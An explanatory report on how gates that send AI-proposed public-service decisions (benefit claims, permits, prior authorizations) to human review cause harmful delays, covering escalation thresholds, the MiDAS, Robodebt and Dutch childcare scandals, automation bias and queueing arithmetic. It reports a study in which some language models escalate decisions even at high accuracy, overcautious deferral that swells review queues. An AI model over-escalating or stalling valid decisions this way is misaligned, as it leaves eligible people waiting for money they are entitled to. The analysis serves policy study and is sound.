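# Harms of delay when cautious limits on AI slow public services

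## Gates on AI decisions and the two ways they go wrong

Public bodies increasingly let AI systems propose decisions that officials used to make unaided, such as whether an applicant qualifies for a benefit, a building plan meets the code, or a health program should pay for an operation. Many of these bodies hold some proposals until a person has checked them. A gate is the rule that determines whether a proposed action takes effect at once, waits for a person to check it, or stops. Gates prevent some wrong decisions, but they also make people wait, including people with valid claims.

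Suppose a woman loses her job and claims unemployment benefit. An AI system reads her wage records and her former employer's statement and correctly finds the claim valid. But because she had two employers that year, the estimated risk of error is slightly above the agency's limit, so the gate holds the claim and sends it to the review queue, where cases wait for a human reviewer. Three weeks later an official opens the file, reads it for ten minutes and agrees with the AI system. The woman gets her money, including arrears, and the agency's records show no error.

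### Three outcomes and two errors

If the gate lets a proposal through, the AI system acts. If the gate escalates the proposal, a person must decide first. If the gate stops the proposal, the action does not happen, and nobody is due to review it unless the applicant complains. Engineers who build AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) use the same three outcomes. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) first applies the rules that forbid actions, then the rules that allow low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. It sorts actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage they would do if wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) likewise reserves human review for actions that are lawful but consequential.

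Public agencies set their gates in very different places. The provincial council of Gipuzkoa in Spain uses an AI system to sort incoming documents, and it classifies nearly 80 percent of them automatically, according to GovInsider's *Spanish local body turns to AI*. Documents in a middle band of confidence need one click from an official, and staff handle the low band by hand. In Scotland, mygov.scot's *Automated decision making* explains, a computer awards certain benefits outright when the applicant meets the criteria, and some cases that fail the criteria go to a case worker. The Scottish system is ordinary automation without AI, but the gate works the same way. The British benefits department has the strictest gate of the three. It told The Independent that a caseworker always decides on an award, so every proposal to award a benefit escalates.

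What separates these arrangements is mostly the threshold, the level of estimated risk above which the gate escalates or stops a proposed decision. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, work out where it should lie if only two costs matter. Let $c_\ell$ be the labor cost of having a person review one case and $c_w$ the cost of acting on a wrong decision. Acting on a decision that has a risk $r$ of being wrong costs $r \times c_w$ on average, while escalating costs $c_\ell$ whether the decision was right or wrong. Escalating is therefore cheaper whenever

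$$r > \frac{c_\ell}{c_w}.$$

If a wrong decision costs four times as much as a review, the gate should escalate every decision with a risk of error above 25 percent. If it costs fifty times as much, the threshold drops to 2 percent. This assumes that the risk estimates are accurate, but for language models they often are not.

An agency can also end up with an escalation threshold it never chose. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight language models a series of tasks, including loan approval, told them how accurate a prediction was likely to be, and let each model choose between acting and escalating. They then estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. It was about 53 percent for GPT-5-mini and about 91 percent for the smaller GPT-5-nano. If an agency leaves escalation to the model and replaces GPT-5-mini with GPT-5-nano, its review queue could grow several times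 over even if its policy stayed the same.

A gate can go wrong in two ways. One is a false pass, a wrong AI decision that the gate lets take effect. This can be a payment to someone who does not qualify, but it can also be a wrongful refusal or accusation, so claimants have their own reasons to want a gate. *The Spectrum of AI Integration* (Martin, Surani and colleagues, 2024) describes a Michigan system that falsely accused thousands of unemployment claimants of fraud; some of them lost their benefits and reported fines as high as $100,000.

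A false block is a correct AI decision that the gate delays or stops. The decision on the woman's claim was one, even though the agency eventually approved it. The review changed only the date of the decision, but that meant she got the money as back pay in week three, when she had needed it for rent in week one. If the eventual approval made her case a success, then no delay that ended in approval could count as a harm.

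Nobody could have known in advance that her claim was sound, and a gate is meant to hold doubtful cases. A false block is therefore an error in the outcome but not necessarily a fault in the rule. Even a well-set gate produces a great many false blocks. With the 25 percent threshold, of every hundred cases the gate escalates at an estimated risk of 26 percent, 74 were right all along. With a 2 percent threshold, about 98 of every hundred cases just above the line are false blocks. The rule may still be worth having, but only if someone has accounted for the harm that waiting does to the people in those cases. The formula above leaves out that harm, including the applicant's three-week wait, because its $c_\ell$ covers only the reviewer's time and effort.

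### Why a wrong payment is easier to see than a late one

A wrong payment has an amount, a date and usually an official who signed it off, so an auditor can find it years later, but a late payment looks like any other once it has arrived.

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the main food aid program in the United States, shows how large the difference can be. The evidence comes from ordinary casework by people, with no gate on AI, but the accounting would be the same with one. State agencies decide who qualifies and for how much. Auditors then reopen a random sample of case files and interview the households again, and the federal government publishes each state's payment error rate, which is the dollars overpaid and underpaid as a share of all benefits. The Department of Agriculture (USDA 2026) put the national rate for fiscal year 2025 at 10.62 percent, or $10.1 billion.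 Under a 2025 law, states with rates at or above 6 percent must start paying between 5 and 15 percent of their benefit costs, most of them as soon as October 2027.

That rate does not include delay. Bergh and Rosenbaum (2026) point out in *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift's Harm to Low-Income Families* that it counts slightly overpaying or underpaying an eligible family as an error, but not keeping the family waiting or wrongly turning it away. A separate measure covers wrongful denials, but it carries no comparable penalty. Bergh and Rosenbaum want Congress to repeal the new charge, but they describe the rule accurately. The rate leaves out many errors. According to Martin and colleagues, nearly half of SNAP denials in 2022 either rested on an incorrect decision by an official or went out without proper notice.

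The government does record lateness. USDA's *Fiscal Year 2025 Application Processing Timeliness* lists the share of applications that each state processed within the limit, which is normally 30 days and 7 for urgent cases. Wisconsin processed 97 percent on time and Georgia 61 percent. But a family that waited 31 days counts the same as one that waited 90, and the figure cannot show whether the time went on a check that found something, a check that found nothing, or an applicant who missed an interview. It also doesn't affect how much any state pays for benefits.

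Fear of blame has the same effect. In *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015) argue that the US Food and Drug Administration, which must approve drugs before they can be sold, worries far more about approving a harmful drug than about withholding a useful one, in part because it wants to avoid blame. They express this imbalance as a weight $w$ on each death a drug causes, with each death it prevents counting as 1. At $w = 1.5$, a drug with a 15 percent chance of saving a patient and a 10 percent chance of killing them is only just acceptable, since $0.15 = 0.10 \times 1.5$, even though taking it raises the patient's chance of survival by five percentage points. They would set $w$ at 1.

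Drug approval is very different from deciding a benefit claim, and there may be good reasons to weight the two errors differently in each. But drug approval shows how a visible comparison can make the imbalance between those errors a public issue. Americans could see that Europeans already had certain drugs, and concern about this "drug lag" helped bring about a 1992 law that set time goals for reviews. The median time to approve a standard drug fell from 22 months in 1993 to about 12 in 2003. A single claim in a review queue offers no such comparison, because nobody can see how much sooner it would have been decided without the gate.

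Governments have done little so far to make up for this. *The human-review queue is the next digital divide*, an opinion piece by Roney Lima do Nascimento in GovInsider, cites an OECD survey in which 35 of 36 member countries used AI somewhere in government but only 10 reported measuring its effects. He also suspects that the queue fills with people whose income varies or whose papers are unusual, who already find government hardest to deal with. That is plausible, since AI systems tend to be unsure about unusual cases, but he gives no data.

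### Gating an AI system and screening people with one

Putting a gate on an AI system's decisions is different from using an AI system to screen people's requests, though the two are easily confused. With a gate, the AI system proposes a decision and a person checks it. With screening, the software looks for signs of fraud or error in what people have submitted, and the people it flags face extra steps. Both can make an applicant wait, but the fixes differ. If a gate produces too many false blocks, the problem is probably the threshold or the number of reviewers. If screening causes the delay, the problem is probably the screening software or what the agency does to people while the software runs.

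In April 2025, the US Social Security Administration began holding benefit claims made by telephone for three days while an anti-fraud algorithm screened them. The algorithm did not decide any claims. Nextgov/FCW's *SSA changes phone fraud policies after finding very little fraud* (2025) reported that the checks found two claims with a high probability of fraud among more than 110,000, and slowed the processing of retirement claims by 25 percent. If each of those 110,000 claims waited the full three days, applicants waited a total of about 330,000 days for the agency to find two likely frauds, though that count leaves out any fraudsters the checks deterred. The agency dropped the hold after about a month but kept the screening, which shows that the screening did not require the wait.

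The hold's contribution to the wider backlog is less clear. A union official said in AARP's *Social Security Drops 3-Day Hold on Benefit Claims by Phone* that the hold was a factor but the lack of staff was the biggest one. The agency pointed to a record number of people reaching retirement age.

The same agency also screened requests to change the bank account that receives a payment. Up to 72 percent of the people it flagged did not try again, which the agency took as a strong sign that many of the requests were not legitimate. That may be right, but Nextgov/FCW noted that some of these people could equally have been real beneficiaries who gave up, and the figures do not distinguish between the two. The agency could therefore count a wrongly blocked beneficiary who gives up as a case of prevented fraud.

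A program can use both arrangements, for instance if one system picks out suspicious applications and another proposes decisions that a person must confirm. Other mixtures fit neither description well. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulates using AI to check a human decision. A caseworker makes the decision, a language model reads the file and flags possible mistakes, and a second official reviews the flags before the benefit goes out. Under the main assumptions, review that relies on risk scores alone costs about seven times as much as review that combines them with AI flags, which suggests that better screening could spare staff a lot of unnecessary checking. But the simulation assumes that one flag in five is false, and each takes five minutes to review. The household may wait much longer than that for the official to become free.

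### Claims, permits and authorizations

A benefit claim is a request for money or help that the law promises to people who meet certain conditions. In the United States, an adjudicator at a state agency decides claims for unemployment benefits. According to Martin and colleagues, the two main questions are whether the claimant earned enough before leaving the job and whether they left through no fault of their own.

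A permit is official permission to do something that would otherwise be unlawful, such as building a house or opening a restaurant. Officials in a local building or planning department decide most permits, though a large or contested project may go to an elected committee. Several agencies may each have to agree before work can begin.

Prior authorization is the approval a doctor or hospital must get from a payer before the payer will cover a patient's treatment, test or drug. The payer may be a private insurer or a public program such as Medicare, the US health insurance for older people, and it often hires a contractor to review requests. The payer decides only whether it will pay, but that decision usually determines whether a patient who cannot otherwise afford the treatment gets it.

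### Where waiting fits among the costs of dealing with the state

Public administration researchers call much of what people go through in such procedures administrative burden. Moynihan, Herd and Harvey (2014), in *Administrative Burden*, define it by three costs: the learning costs of finding out about a program, the compliance costs of meeting its rules, and the psychological costs, such as stress and stigma. Waiting adds to all three. A claimant who hears nothing has to find out why, may have to replace expired documents, and worries in the meantime. Some of the harm falls outside this definition. Three weeks without income would hurt even if the claimant never had to make a phone call, and that harm is part of the delay cost, the damage done by each further day of waiting.

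Herd and Moynihan (2018), in *Administrative Burden*, accept that some burdens are unavoidable and that the state has a legitimate interest in telling the eligible from the ineligible. They ask how far that interest extends. Losing one eligible person for each fraud prevented may be tolerable, but losing ten or a hundred may not be. The same question applies to a gate on AI decisions, with days of waiting in place of people lost, provided that someone knows both how long the gate delays decisions and how much it prevents.

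Most of the measured harm of delay comes from human slowness, not from gates on AI systems. Martin and colleagues report that states paid unemployment benefits on time for 97 percent of applications before the COVID-19 pandemic, but for less than 60 percent when claims surged. Applicants waited because offices had too few staff and old computer systems. Their experience can show how much harm a day of waiting does, since running out of money does the same damage whatever caused the delay, but it cannot show how many days a gate on AI adds. That depends on how many cases the gate escalates and how quickly reviewers get to them, and few agencies have published either figure.

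## Why AI decisions are sent to human review, and what review catches

Agencies send AI decisions to human review partly because earlier systems accused people of fraud or of owing money without a proper check. The best-known cases come from Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands. Those systems used simple calculations and risk scores, not the language models agencies are trying out now, but the cases still shape the debate about human review.

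### Systems that accused people wrongly

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let a system called MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) decide whether claimants had committed fraud. People claim benefits by the week, but the agency often had only quarterly wage figures, so it spread each quarter's wages evenly over its weeks. Suppose a man earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses his job and claims benefits for the other eight. Averaging gives him wages of $500 in every week, so he appears to have hidden $500 a week while claiming benefits, even though everything he reported was true.

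Michigan's MiDAS unemployment system treated any discrepancy, however minor, as fraud and gave claimants ten days to respond, according to the Daily Press article *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). Charette describes a 400 percent penalty in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*. Someone accused of wrongly taking $1,000 could owe $5,000, which the state could take from wages and tax refunds. In tens of thousands of cases, no official checked the accusation first. The agency had planned to save money by cutting more than 400 jobs, about a third of its staff.

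The agency later reviewed all the fraud findings from this period that claimants had not appealed. It reversed 85 percent of the 40,195 that the computer had made alone, as it reported in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). (The error rate of 93 percent that many accounts give comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) covered.) In most of the cases the agency reversed, the claimant had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to cheat, so they may have owed the overpayment but not the penalty.

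Michigan stopped making fraud findings by computer alone in August 2015 and later began refunding $20.8 million. The refunds did not make up for the harm done in the meantime. People had lost their homes or gone bankrupt, as Carr (2024) recounts in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. The State of Michigan (2022) agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a class action, and a court approved the settlement in January 2024, nearly nine years after the suit began. The class included only people whose money the state had first taken on or after March 9, 2015.

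Australia made much the same mistake on a larger scale. From July 2015 to November 2019, a scheme that became known as Robodebt took people's income from tax records, spread it evenly over two-week periods and compared the result with what they had reported when they claimed benefits. If the two differed and the person did not supply better information, the government demanded money back. The arithmetic needed no AI, but automation greatly increased the number of cases. Staff had been able to investigate only about 20,000 discrepancies a year, and the new system sent out about 20,000 letters a week, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* (2017). The shortage of staff had limited how many people the department could wrongly pursue.

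In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The judge pointed out that many people on benefits have casual or seasonal work, so officials should have known that averaging their income would often give the wrong figure. The government refunded the money and paid another A$112 million. In June 2026 a court approved a further A$475 million for about 125,000 people. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) put the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion and reported that some of those affected had gone without food or died by suicide.

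In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, staff examined applications by hand, but from 2013 the tax authority, which pays the benefit, used a risk model to choose which ones. Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the model treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk and that staff received no explanation of its scores. A family that could not document a small part of its childcare costs could have to repay the whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. The authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents. The Dutch cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021, and the government promised each victim at least €30,000.

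All three systems accused people or took money from them, and none did its damage by granting a benefit too quickly. This difference matters because claimants keep their money while an official checks a debt before collection, but go without while an official checks an award before payment. The scandals are therefore strong evidence for sending accusations and recoveries to human review, but hardly any evidence for sending grants there.

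However, agencies do make wrong grants on a large scale. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 11 percent of the unemployment benefits paid in the United States during the pandemic, about $100 billion, were fraudulent. An overpayment can also become a debt for the claimant later, and both MiDAS and Robodebt were meant to find overpayments. These are reasons to check some grants before paying them, but they mostly concern public money, and an agency should weigh them against the harm the wait does to the applicant.

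### Which decisions the law sends to a person

A system can use risk scores to select cases for human review, but in many programs the law first determines which cases need it. The law may require a person to review every case in a sensitive field, or only actions that hurt the applicant or can't be undone. The 2012 federal guidance on unemployment insurance that Ho and colleagues describe uses a different test. States may automate some decisions if the facts "lead to only one conclusion", but otherwise an adjudicator must step in.

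California's law on health insurers, SB 1120, comes closest to following the lesson of the scandals. Since January 2025, an insurer's software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity; only a physician or another qualified clinician may. Arizona and Texas passed similar laws in 2025, and Medicare's AI-assisted authorization pilot, WISeR, also requires a clinician to confirm a refusal. California's ban covers only actions that go against the patient, but another sentence of the law reserves all determinations of medical necessity to clinicians, so it is not entirely clear whether software may approve care automatically. The law is also unusual in naming delay as a harm, but it forbids only delay by the software. When a request is waiting for a clinician, the insurer must meet separate, older time limits.

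After the failures in fraud detection, the US Labor Department told states in a January 2021 letter that only staff, never an automated system, may make findings of fraud or overpayment. If this rule had applied in 2013, Michigan could not have run MiDAS as it did. But the letter also requires staff to make ordinary eligibility decisions, so states must send routine awards to staff as well as accusations of fraud. Other federal standards cover timeliness.

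The main document for federal agencies is memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025 to replace a 2024 memo. Its strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to adopt minimum practices for these systems, including testing, monitoring and human oversight. The practices apply to both grants and refusals, but the provision on appeals is for people negatively affected, who should have access to timely human review. An agency's chief AI officer may waive a practice that would increase risk overall or seriously impede critical operations, so an agency could perhaps use a waiver to shorten a harmful review queue. However, the memo addresses delay mainly as a problem with appeals rather than as a harm that oversight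 itself can cause.

Martin and colleagues, several of whom also worked on *Evaluation as Due Process*, objected that the earlier memo applied a fixed set of safeguards to any system that counted as affecting people's rights, whether it decided claims by itself or did something much more modest. M-25-21 still divides systems into two classes. Martin and colleagues give the example of a right to opt out of AI review. If that right covered software that only checks forms for blank entries, and many people opted out, the agency would have to run two systems side by side, and everyone's claim could take longer. They prefer the approach of *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case on disability benefits, in which the amount of procedure depends on the interests at stake, the risk of a wrong decision and the burden on the government.

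European law distinguishes less sharply between grants and refusals. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that national or EU law authorizes with suitable safeguards, so a country can allow its benefits agency to automate awards. European regulators have said that token human involvement is not enough and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The article covers both favorable and unfavorable decisions, although few people would contest an award, and it does not mention the harm of waiting for a reviewer.

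Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems. These include systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits, so the same rule again covers both grants and refusals. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, override it and stop it, and must stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The article does not require a person to approve each benefit decision before it takes effect, so a review queue is only one way of complying. Like the GDPR, it does not count delay as a harm. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for systems of this kind, to December 2027 at the latest.

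In Australia, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended several protections that would not delay the approval of benefits. It said the government should tell people in plain language when it uses automated decisions, give them a clear way to seek review, open its rules and algorithms to independent experts, and consider creating a body to audit such systems. The commission also wanted the benefits agency to stop collecting a debt while someone disputes it, unless a law expressly allows otherwise. This pause is a deliberate delay that favors the claimant. Carney, in *Access to Welfare Justice After the Robodebt Royal Commission*, considers the reforms better at protecting individual rights than at removing the structural causes of such failures.

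### Merit staffing

In the United States, merit staffing rules, which are older than AI laws, do as much as any of those laws to send benefit decisions to people. They require states to fill certain jobs in benefits agencies with civil servants hired and promoted on ability, and to protect those employees from political pressure. Ho and colleagues argue that the rules protect applicants but also hinder useful automation.

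The merit hiring rules began partly as a remedy for delay. The Social Security Act of 1935 let states choose who ran their unemployment programs. Reports soon emerged that payments were arriving weeks late, and critics blamed officials who owed their jobs to political connections. In 1939 Congress required states to hire on merit. This gave applicants more competent adjudicators and some assurance that a change of governor would not affect how the agency treated their claims.

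It is hard to tell which tasks the rules reserve for these employees. The Labor Department tells states to ask whether a task is "inherently governmental", a test that comes from federal rules on hiring contractors. Its 2021 letter lists analyzing the facts of a claim and advising a claimant about eligibility as reserved tasks. Read strictly, the letter rules out a chatbot that tells a claimant whether she qualifies, and perhaps an AI system that analyzes her file for an adjudicator. Yet the 2012 guidance accepts that some states already decide simple issues without an adjudicator. Given this ambiguity, a cautious state could reasonably conclude that it should send everything to human review.

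The food aid program, SNAP, has the same problem under a different rule. Federal regulations allow only merit staff to interview applicants and certify them for benefits. A study for the US Department of Agriculture interpreted this as requiring a merit worker to make the final decision on every case, although, as Ho and colleagues point out, the regulation does not use those words. According to the department's summary of the study, software could prepare a case, but a worker still had to review each change it made, so the number of tasks did not fall, even if each one took less time.

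The pandemic turned this into a serious conflict. Unemployment claims reached as much as 33 times their normal level. One state estimated that it needed at least three times its usual staff, but its workforce grew by only 42 percent. Payments across the country fell far behind. As Ho and colleagues see it, states had to choose between breaking the timeliness rules and risking a breach of the staffing rules, and many chose to experiment with AI. One state claims that its system cleared a huge backlog in a month.

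It is hard to know how much of the waiting the staffing rules caused, because a surge of that size would have overwhelmed the agencies under almost any rules. The argument better explains why states automate timidly or without telling anyone. A state that suspects it is breaking federal rules has little reason to publish its results, so other states cannot learn from them.

Ho and colleagues would make evaluation the main safeguard. An agency would have to measure whether its staff, its AI system or the two together make the fewest wrong decisions, and they argue that due process already requires this. Their proposal has an advantage over simply requiring human review, because it would show whether the human helps. It does less for the individual claimant. If a system is right 98 percent of the time, a claimant in the other 2 percent still needs a way to have someone look at her case again.

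### How many errors reviewers catch

MiDAS offers a rough test of human review because the agency referred 22,589 of the cases that the computer had started to an investigator. When the agency reexamined these cases in 2017, it reversed 44 percent of the fraud findings, compared with 85 percent of those the computer had made alone. The investigators may have prevented many false accusations, but the agency did not assign cases at random, so the ones they received may have been different from the start. Almost 10,000 wrong findings still got past the investigators.

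Most of these errors came from the agency's own method. In *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), a progress report on the cases that staff had handled, the agency attributed 72 percent of the reversals to its averaging of quarterly wages. A reviewer who applied the same rule to the same file as the computer would reach the same answer, so a second look of that kind was of little use. Another 15 percent of the reversals happened because the agency reached the claimant and learned something new.

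Reviewers can miss errors in the claimant's favor too. Charette cites an automated system at the US Department of Veterans Affairs that gave veterans considerably higher disability benefits than a human rater would have approved. Staff overrode only 2 percent of its 1.4 million ratings. A low override rate can mean that a system is nearly always right, but this one was not, so the rate suggests that staff deferred to it.

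Experiments measure this better because researchers can plant errors and count how many people notice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, they classified about 80 percent of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced radiologists got 20 percent right and the most experienced got 46 percent right.

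Training does not seem to solve the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with advice from a language model. All the doctors had taken a course on using AI. For half of them, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three of the cases. That group scored about 73 percent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 percent for the other group. The doctors were free to consult or ignore the advice, whereas an official reviewing a decision has to approve or reject it.

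Bias is harder still to notice, because it may not show in any single case. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, had 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy make hiring and lending decisions with help from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one. Task design also affects how many errors people catch. Beck and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check AI suggestions in a labeling task. Participants who had to correct each error they flagged made less effort and accepted more wrong suggestions. A benefits official who must write a justification only when disagreeing with the AI has a similar incentive to accept its suggestions.

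Some experiments find no sign that people trust machines too much. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants. Participants did not follow an algorithm's advice any more than the same advice from a human expert. The civil servants took part shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which may have made them warier than usual. The results also don't show that reviewers catch an algorithm's mistakes, since people miss their colleagues' mistakes too.

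None of these experiments tested caseworkers on real benefit claims, so they don't show that a benefits office would have a detection rate of 20 or 46 percent. An official with payslips and a clear rule may do much better than a radiologist with an ambiguous image, but an official rushing through a long queue may do worse.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and, drawing on earlier research of this kind, argued that most of them ask people to do something they cannot reliably do. In Green's view, such policies can be worse than useless because they give agencies an excuse to use flawed systems and shift blame for mistakes from the people who bought or designed the software to the official who reviewed the decision. Green proposes that agencies first justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the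 planned oversight works, then submit both to public scrutiny.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue in *Humans in the Loop* that catching errors is only one of the jobs a human reviewer can do. A reviewer can also take responsibility for the decision, treat the applicant with dignity, or slow the process down. This is a fair argument against removing people wherever they fail to improve accuracy. But slowing the process down is useful when an agency is about to seize someone's wages, and harmful when it is about to pay the rent of someone who qualifies. And a reviewer who never meets the applicant and approves nearly everything does little for the applicant's dignity.

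Green's alternative also has a weakness, because institutions can fail as badly as individual reviewers. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) records that the head of the inquiry found the ombudsman's office, the appeals tribunal and other official checks ineffective in hindering the scheme. Martin and colleagues suggest a more modest measure that would work alongside either approach, in which the agency regularly has people check a random sample of the AI system's outputs for errors and unfairness. This would not help a particular claimant in time, but it could reveal a faulty method like wage averaging if the checkers may question the method and do not just repeat it. It also delays nobody, because the decisions take effect while the checking goes on.

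If reviewers catch only some of the errors, a gate prevents less harm but causes the same delay. In the earlier example of a hundred cases escalated at a 26 percent risk, perfect reviewers would prevent 26 errors while 74 people with correct decisions waited, or about three people waiting for each error prevented. If reviewers catch half the errors, they prevent 13 while the same 74 people wait, or nearly six for each error prevented. If they catch 20 percent, about 14 people wait for each error prevented. The errors they miss are false passes that now have an official's approval, which may make them harder to challenge.

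When an agency finds that it is missing errors, raising the detection rate of its reviews may well do more good than sending more cases to review. Lowering the threshold for escalation could catch a few more errors, but it also makes more people wait for the same imperfect check. The threshold calculation should therefore include the detection rate. In Michigan, raising that rate would have meant getting weekly wage records from employers, which the agency often found difficult. Without those records, an investigator who averaged the wages as MiDAS did would have added days to the process and still confirmed the false accusation.

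## How limited review capacity turns caution into waiting

The woman with two employers waited three weeks for an official to read her file, which took ten minutes, and approve her claim. Almost all of her delay came from the cases ahead of hers. The length of such a queue depends on how many cases the gate escalates and how many the reviewers can handle, and an agency can easily change the number it escalates without thinking about the reviewers' capacity.

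### From the share escalated to the length of the wait

The arrival rate, $\lambda$, is the number of cases that reach the reviewers in a day. The service rate, $\mu$, is the number they can finish in a day if they always have work. Utilization is the arrival rate divided by the service rate, $\rho = \lambda / \mu$.

In a hypothetical agency, an AI system processes all 1,000 applications that arrive each working day, and reviewers can clear 100 cases a day. If the gate escalates 9.5 percent of applications, reviewers receive 95 cases a day, utilization is 95 percent, and the queue stays short. If the gate escalates 12 percent, they receive 120 cases a day and the queue grows by 20 a day. After 60 working days, 1,200 cases are waiting, and a new one waits about 12 working days while reviewers clear those ahead of it.

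It may seem odd that a queue forms at all when reviewers can do more work than they get. But cases arrive irregularly and some take much longer than others, so work piles up on bad days, and reviewers can't save the idle hours of a quiet day for later. The Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, which dates from the early 1930s, gives the mean wait before a reviewer opens a file:

$$W_q = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho} \times \frac{1+c_s^2}{2} \times E[S].$$

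$E[S]$ is the average time a review takes. For a team that clears 100 cases a day, it is a hundredth of a day. The middle factor reflects how much review times vary, where $c_s^2$ is their variance divided by the square of their mean. If every case takes equally long, this factor is one half, and a few very long cases can push it well above one. The first factor reflects congestion and equals 1 when reviewers are busy half the time, 19 at 95 percent utilization and 99 at 99 percent. At 100 percent or more, the formula no longer applies and the queue keeps growing.

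For the invented agency, with $c_s^2 = 1$ and an eight-hour day, the formula gives these long-run averages:

| Share escalated | Utilization | Mean wait | Files waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 percent | 80 percent | 19 minutes | 3 |
| 9 percent | 90 percent | 43 minutes | 8 |
| 9.5 percent | 95 percent | 1.5 hours | 18 |
| 9.9 percent | 99 percent | 1 working day | 98 |
| 12 percent | 120 percent | grows without limit | grows by 20 a day |

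An increase from 8 to 9 percent adds 24 minutes to the mean wait, while the smaller increase from 9.5 to 9.9 percent adds more than six hours.

The formula is a theorem, but a real agency may not meet its assumptions. Cases must arrive at random, independently of one another and at a steady average rate, and a single reviewer must take them from a single queue. The table treats the whole team as one very fast reviewer, which makes little difference near capacity. With ten reviewers who each clear ten cases a day, the mean wait at 9.5 percent is about 1.3 hours instead of 1.5.

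The assumption that all cases share one queue is more doubtful. Suppose 30 percent of escalated cases need a specialist, and the specialists can clear 25 cases a day out of the team's total of 100. If 9.5 percent of applications are escalated, 28.5 cases a day go to the specialists, so their queue grows without limit even though the team as a whole has spare capacity. Random arrivals are also an optimistic assumption, since applications may bunch around deadlines or after a large layoff. Kingman's approximation, a later extension of the formula, replaces the 1 in the middle factor with a measure of bunching, so bunched arrivals lengthen the wait in the same way as uneven review times.

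An agency that looks only at its average wait could miss a growing queue for months. After 60 days with 12 percent of cases sent to review, 880 of every 1,000 applicants still get an immediate decision, so the mean wait for all applicants is under a day and a half. Roney Lima do Nascimento wrote in GovInsider that a system can speed up 80 percent of cases and still slow down the other 20 percent.

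### Why a small change in the threshold can have a large effect

Suppose that 25 of every 1,000 applications have an estimated risk of error between 8 and 10 percent. If the agency lowers its escalation threshold from 10 to 8 percent, the share of applications escalated rises from 9.5 to 12 percent. About two of the 25 extra cases each day are wrong, so the lower threshold seems to correct about two more errors a day in return for some extra waiting.

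The agency may correct fewer errors than before. The reviewers still check only 100 cases a day, and if they take them in order of arrival, about 21 now come from the new low-risk group and 79 from the riskier group that the gate was already escalating. If 20 percent of the riskier cases are wrong, reviewers who catch every error used to correct 19 a day and now correct about 18. The wrong decisions still in the queue do no damage as long as they have not taken effect, but they remain uncorrected, and people with correct decisions have to wait too.

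Even when reviewers are below capacity, each escalated case makes other people wait. On average, 18 files are waiting at 95 escalated cases a day, and 23 at 96. The extra case therefore adds five days of waiting in total, about a quarter of a day for its own applicant and the rest for other applicants.

Much of the research on when an AI system should hand a case to a person, including DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's rule, leaves out the delay that each review causes for other cases. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction*, calculate for 15 datasets how low the cost of a review must be for it to be worthwhile, but they assume a fixed cost per review. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, object that an expert team has a fixed number of hours, so the real cost of a review is the delay it causes everyone behind it, which rises with the backlog.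 In their model, the best threshold for handing over a case therefore changes with the backlog.

Wang and Rachev also consider an AI system that becomes less reliable, as it may when the cases it handles change. A cautious gate then escalates more cases, but the number of reviewers does not automatically rise, so their workload jumps just when the agency most needs them to be careful. Wang and Rachev prove that, beyond a certain combination of caseload and unreliability, no escalation policy can both maintain the safety standard and keep the queue from growing without limit. This result holds within a model that puts a money price on every harm, including delay, but the basic problem of too few reviewers for the added cases does not depend on that model.

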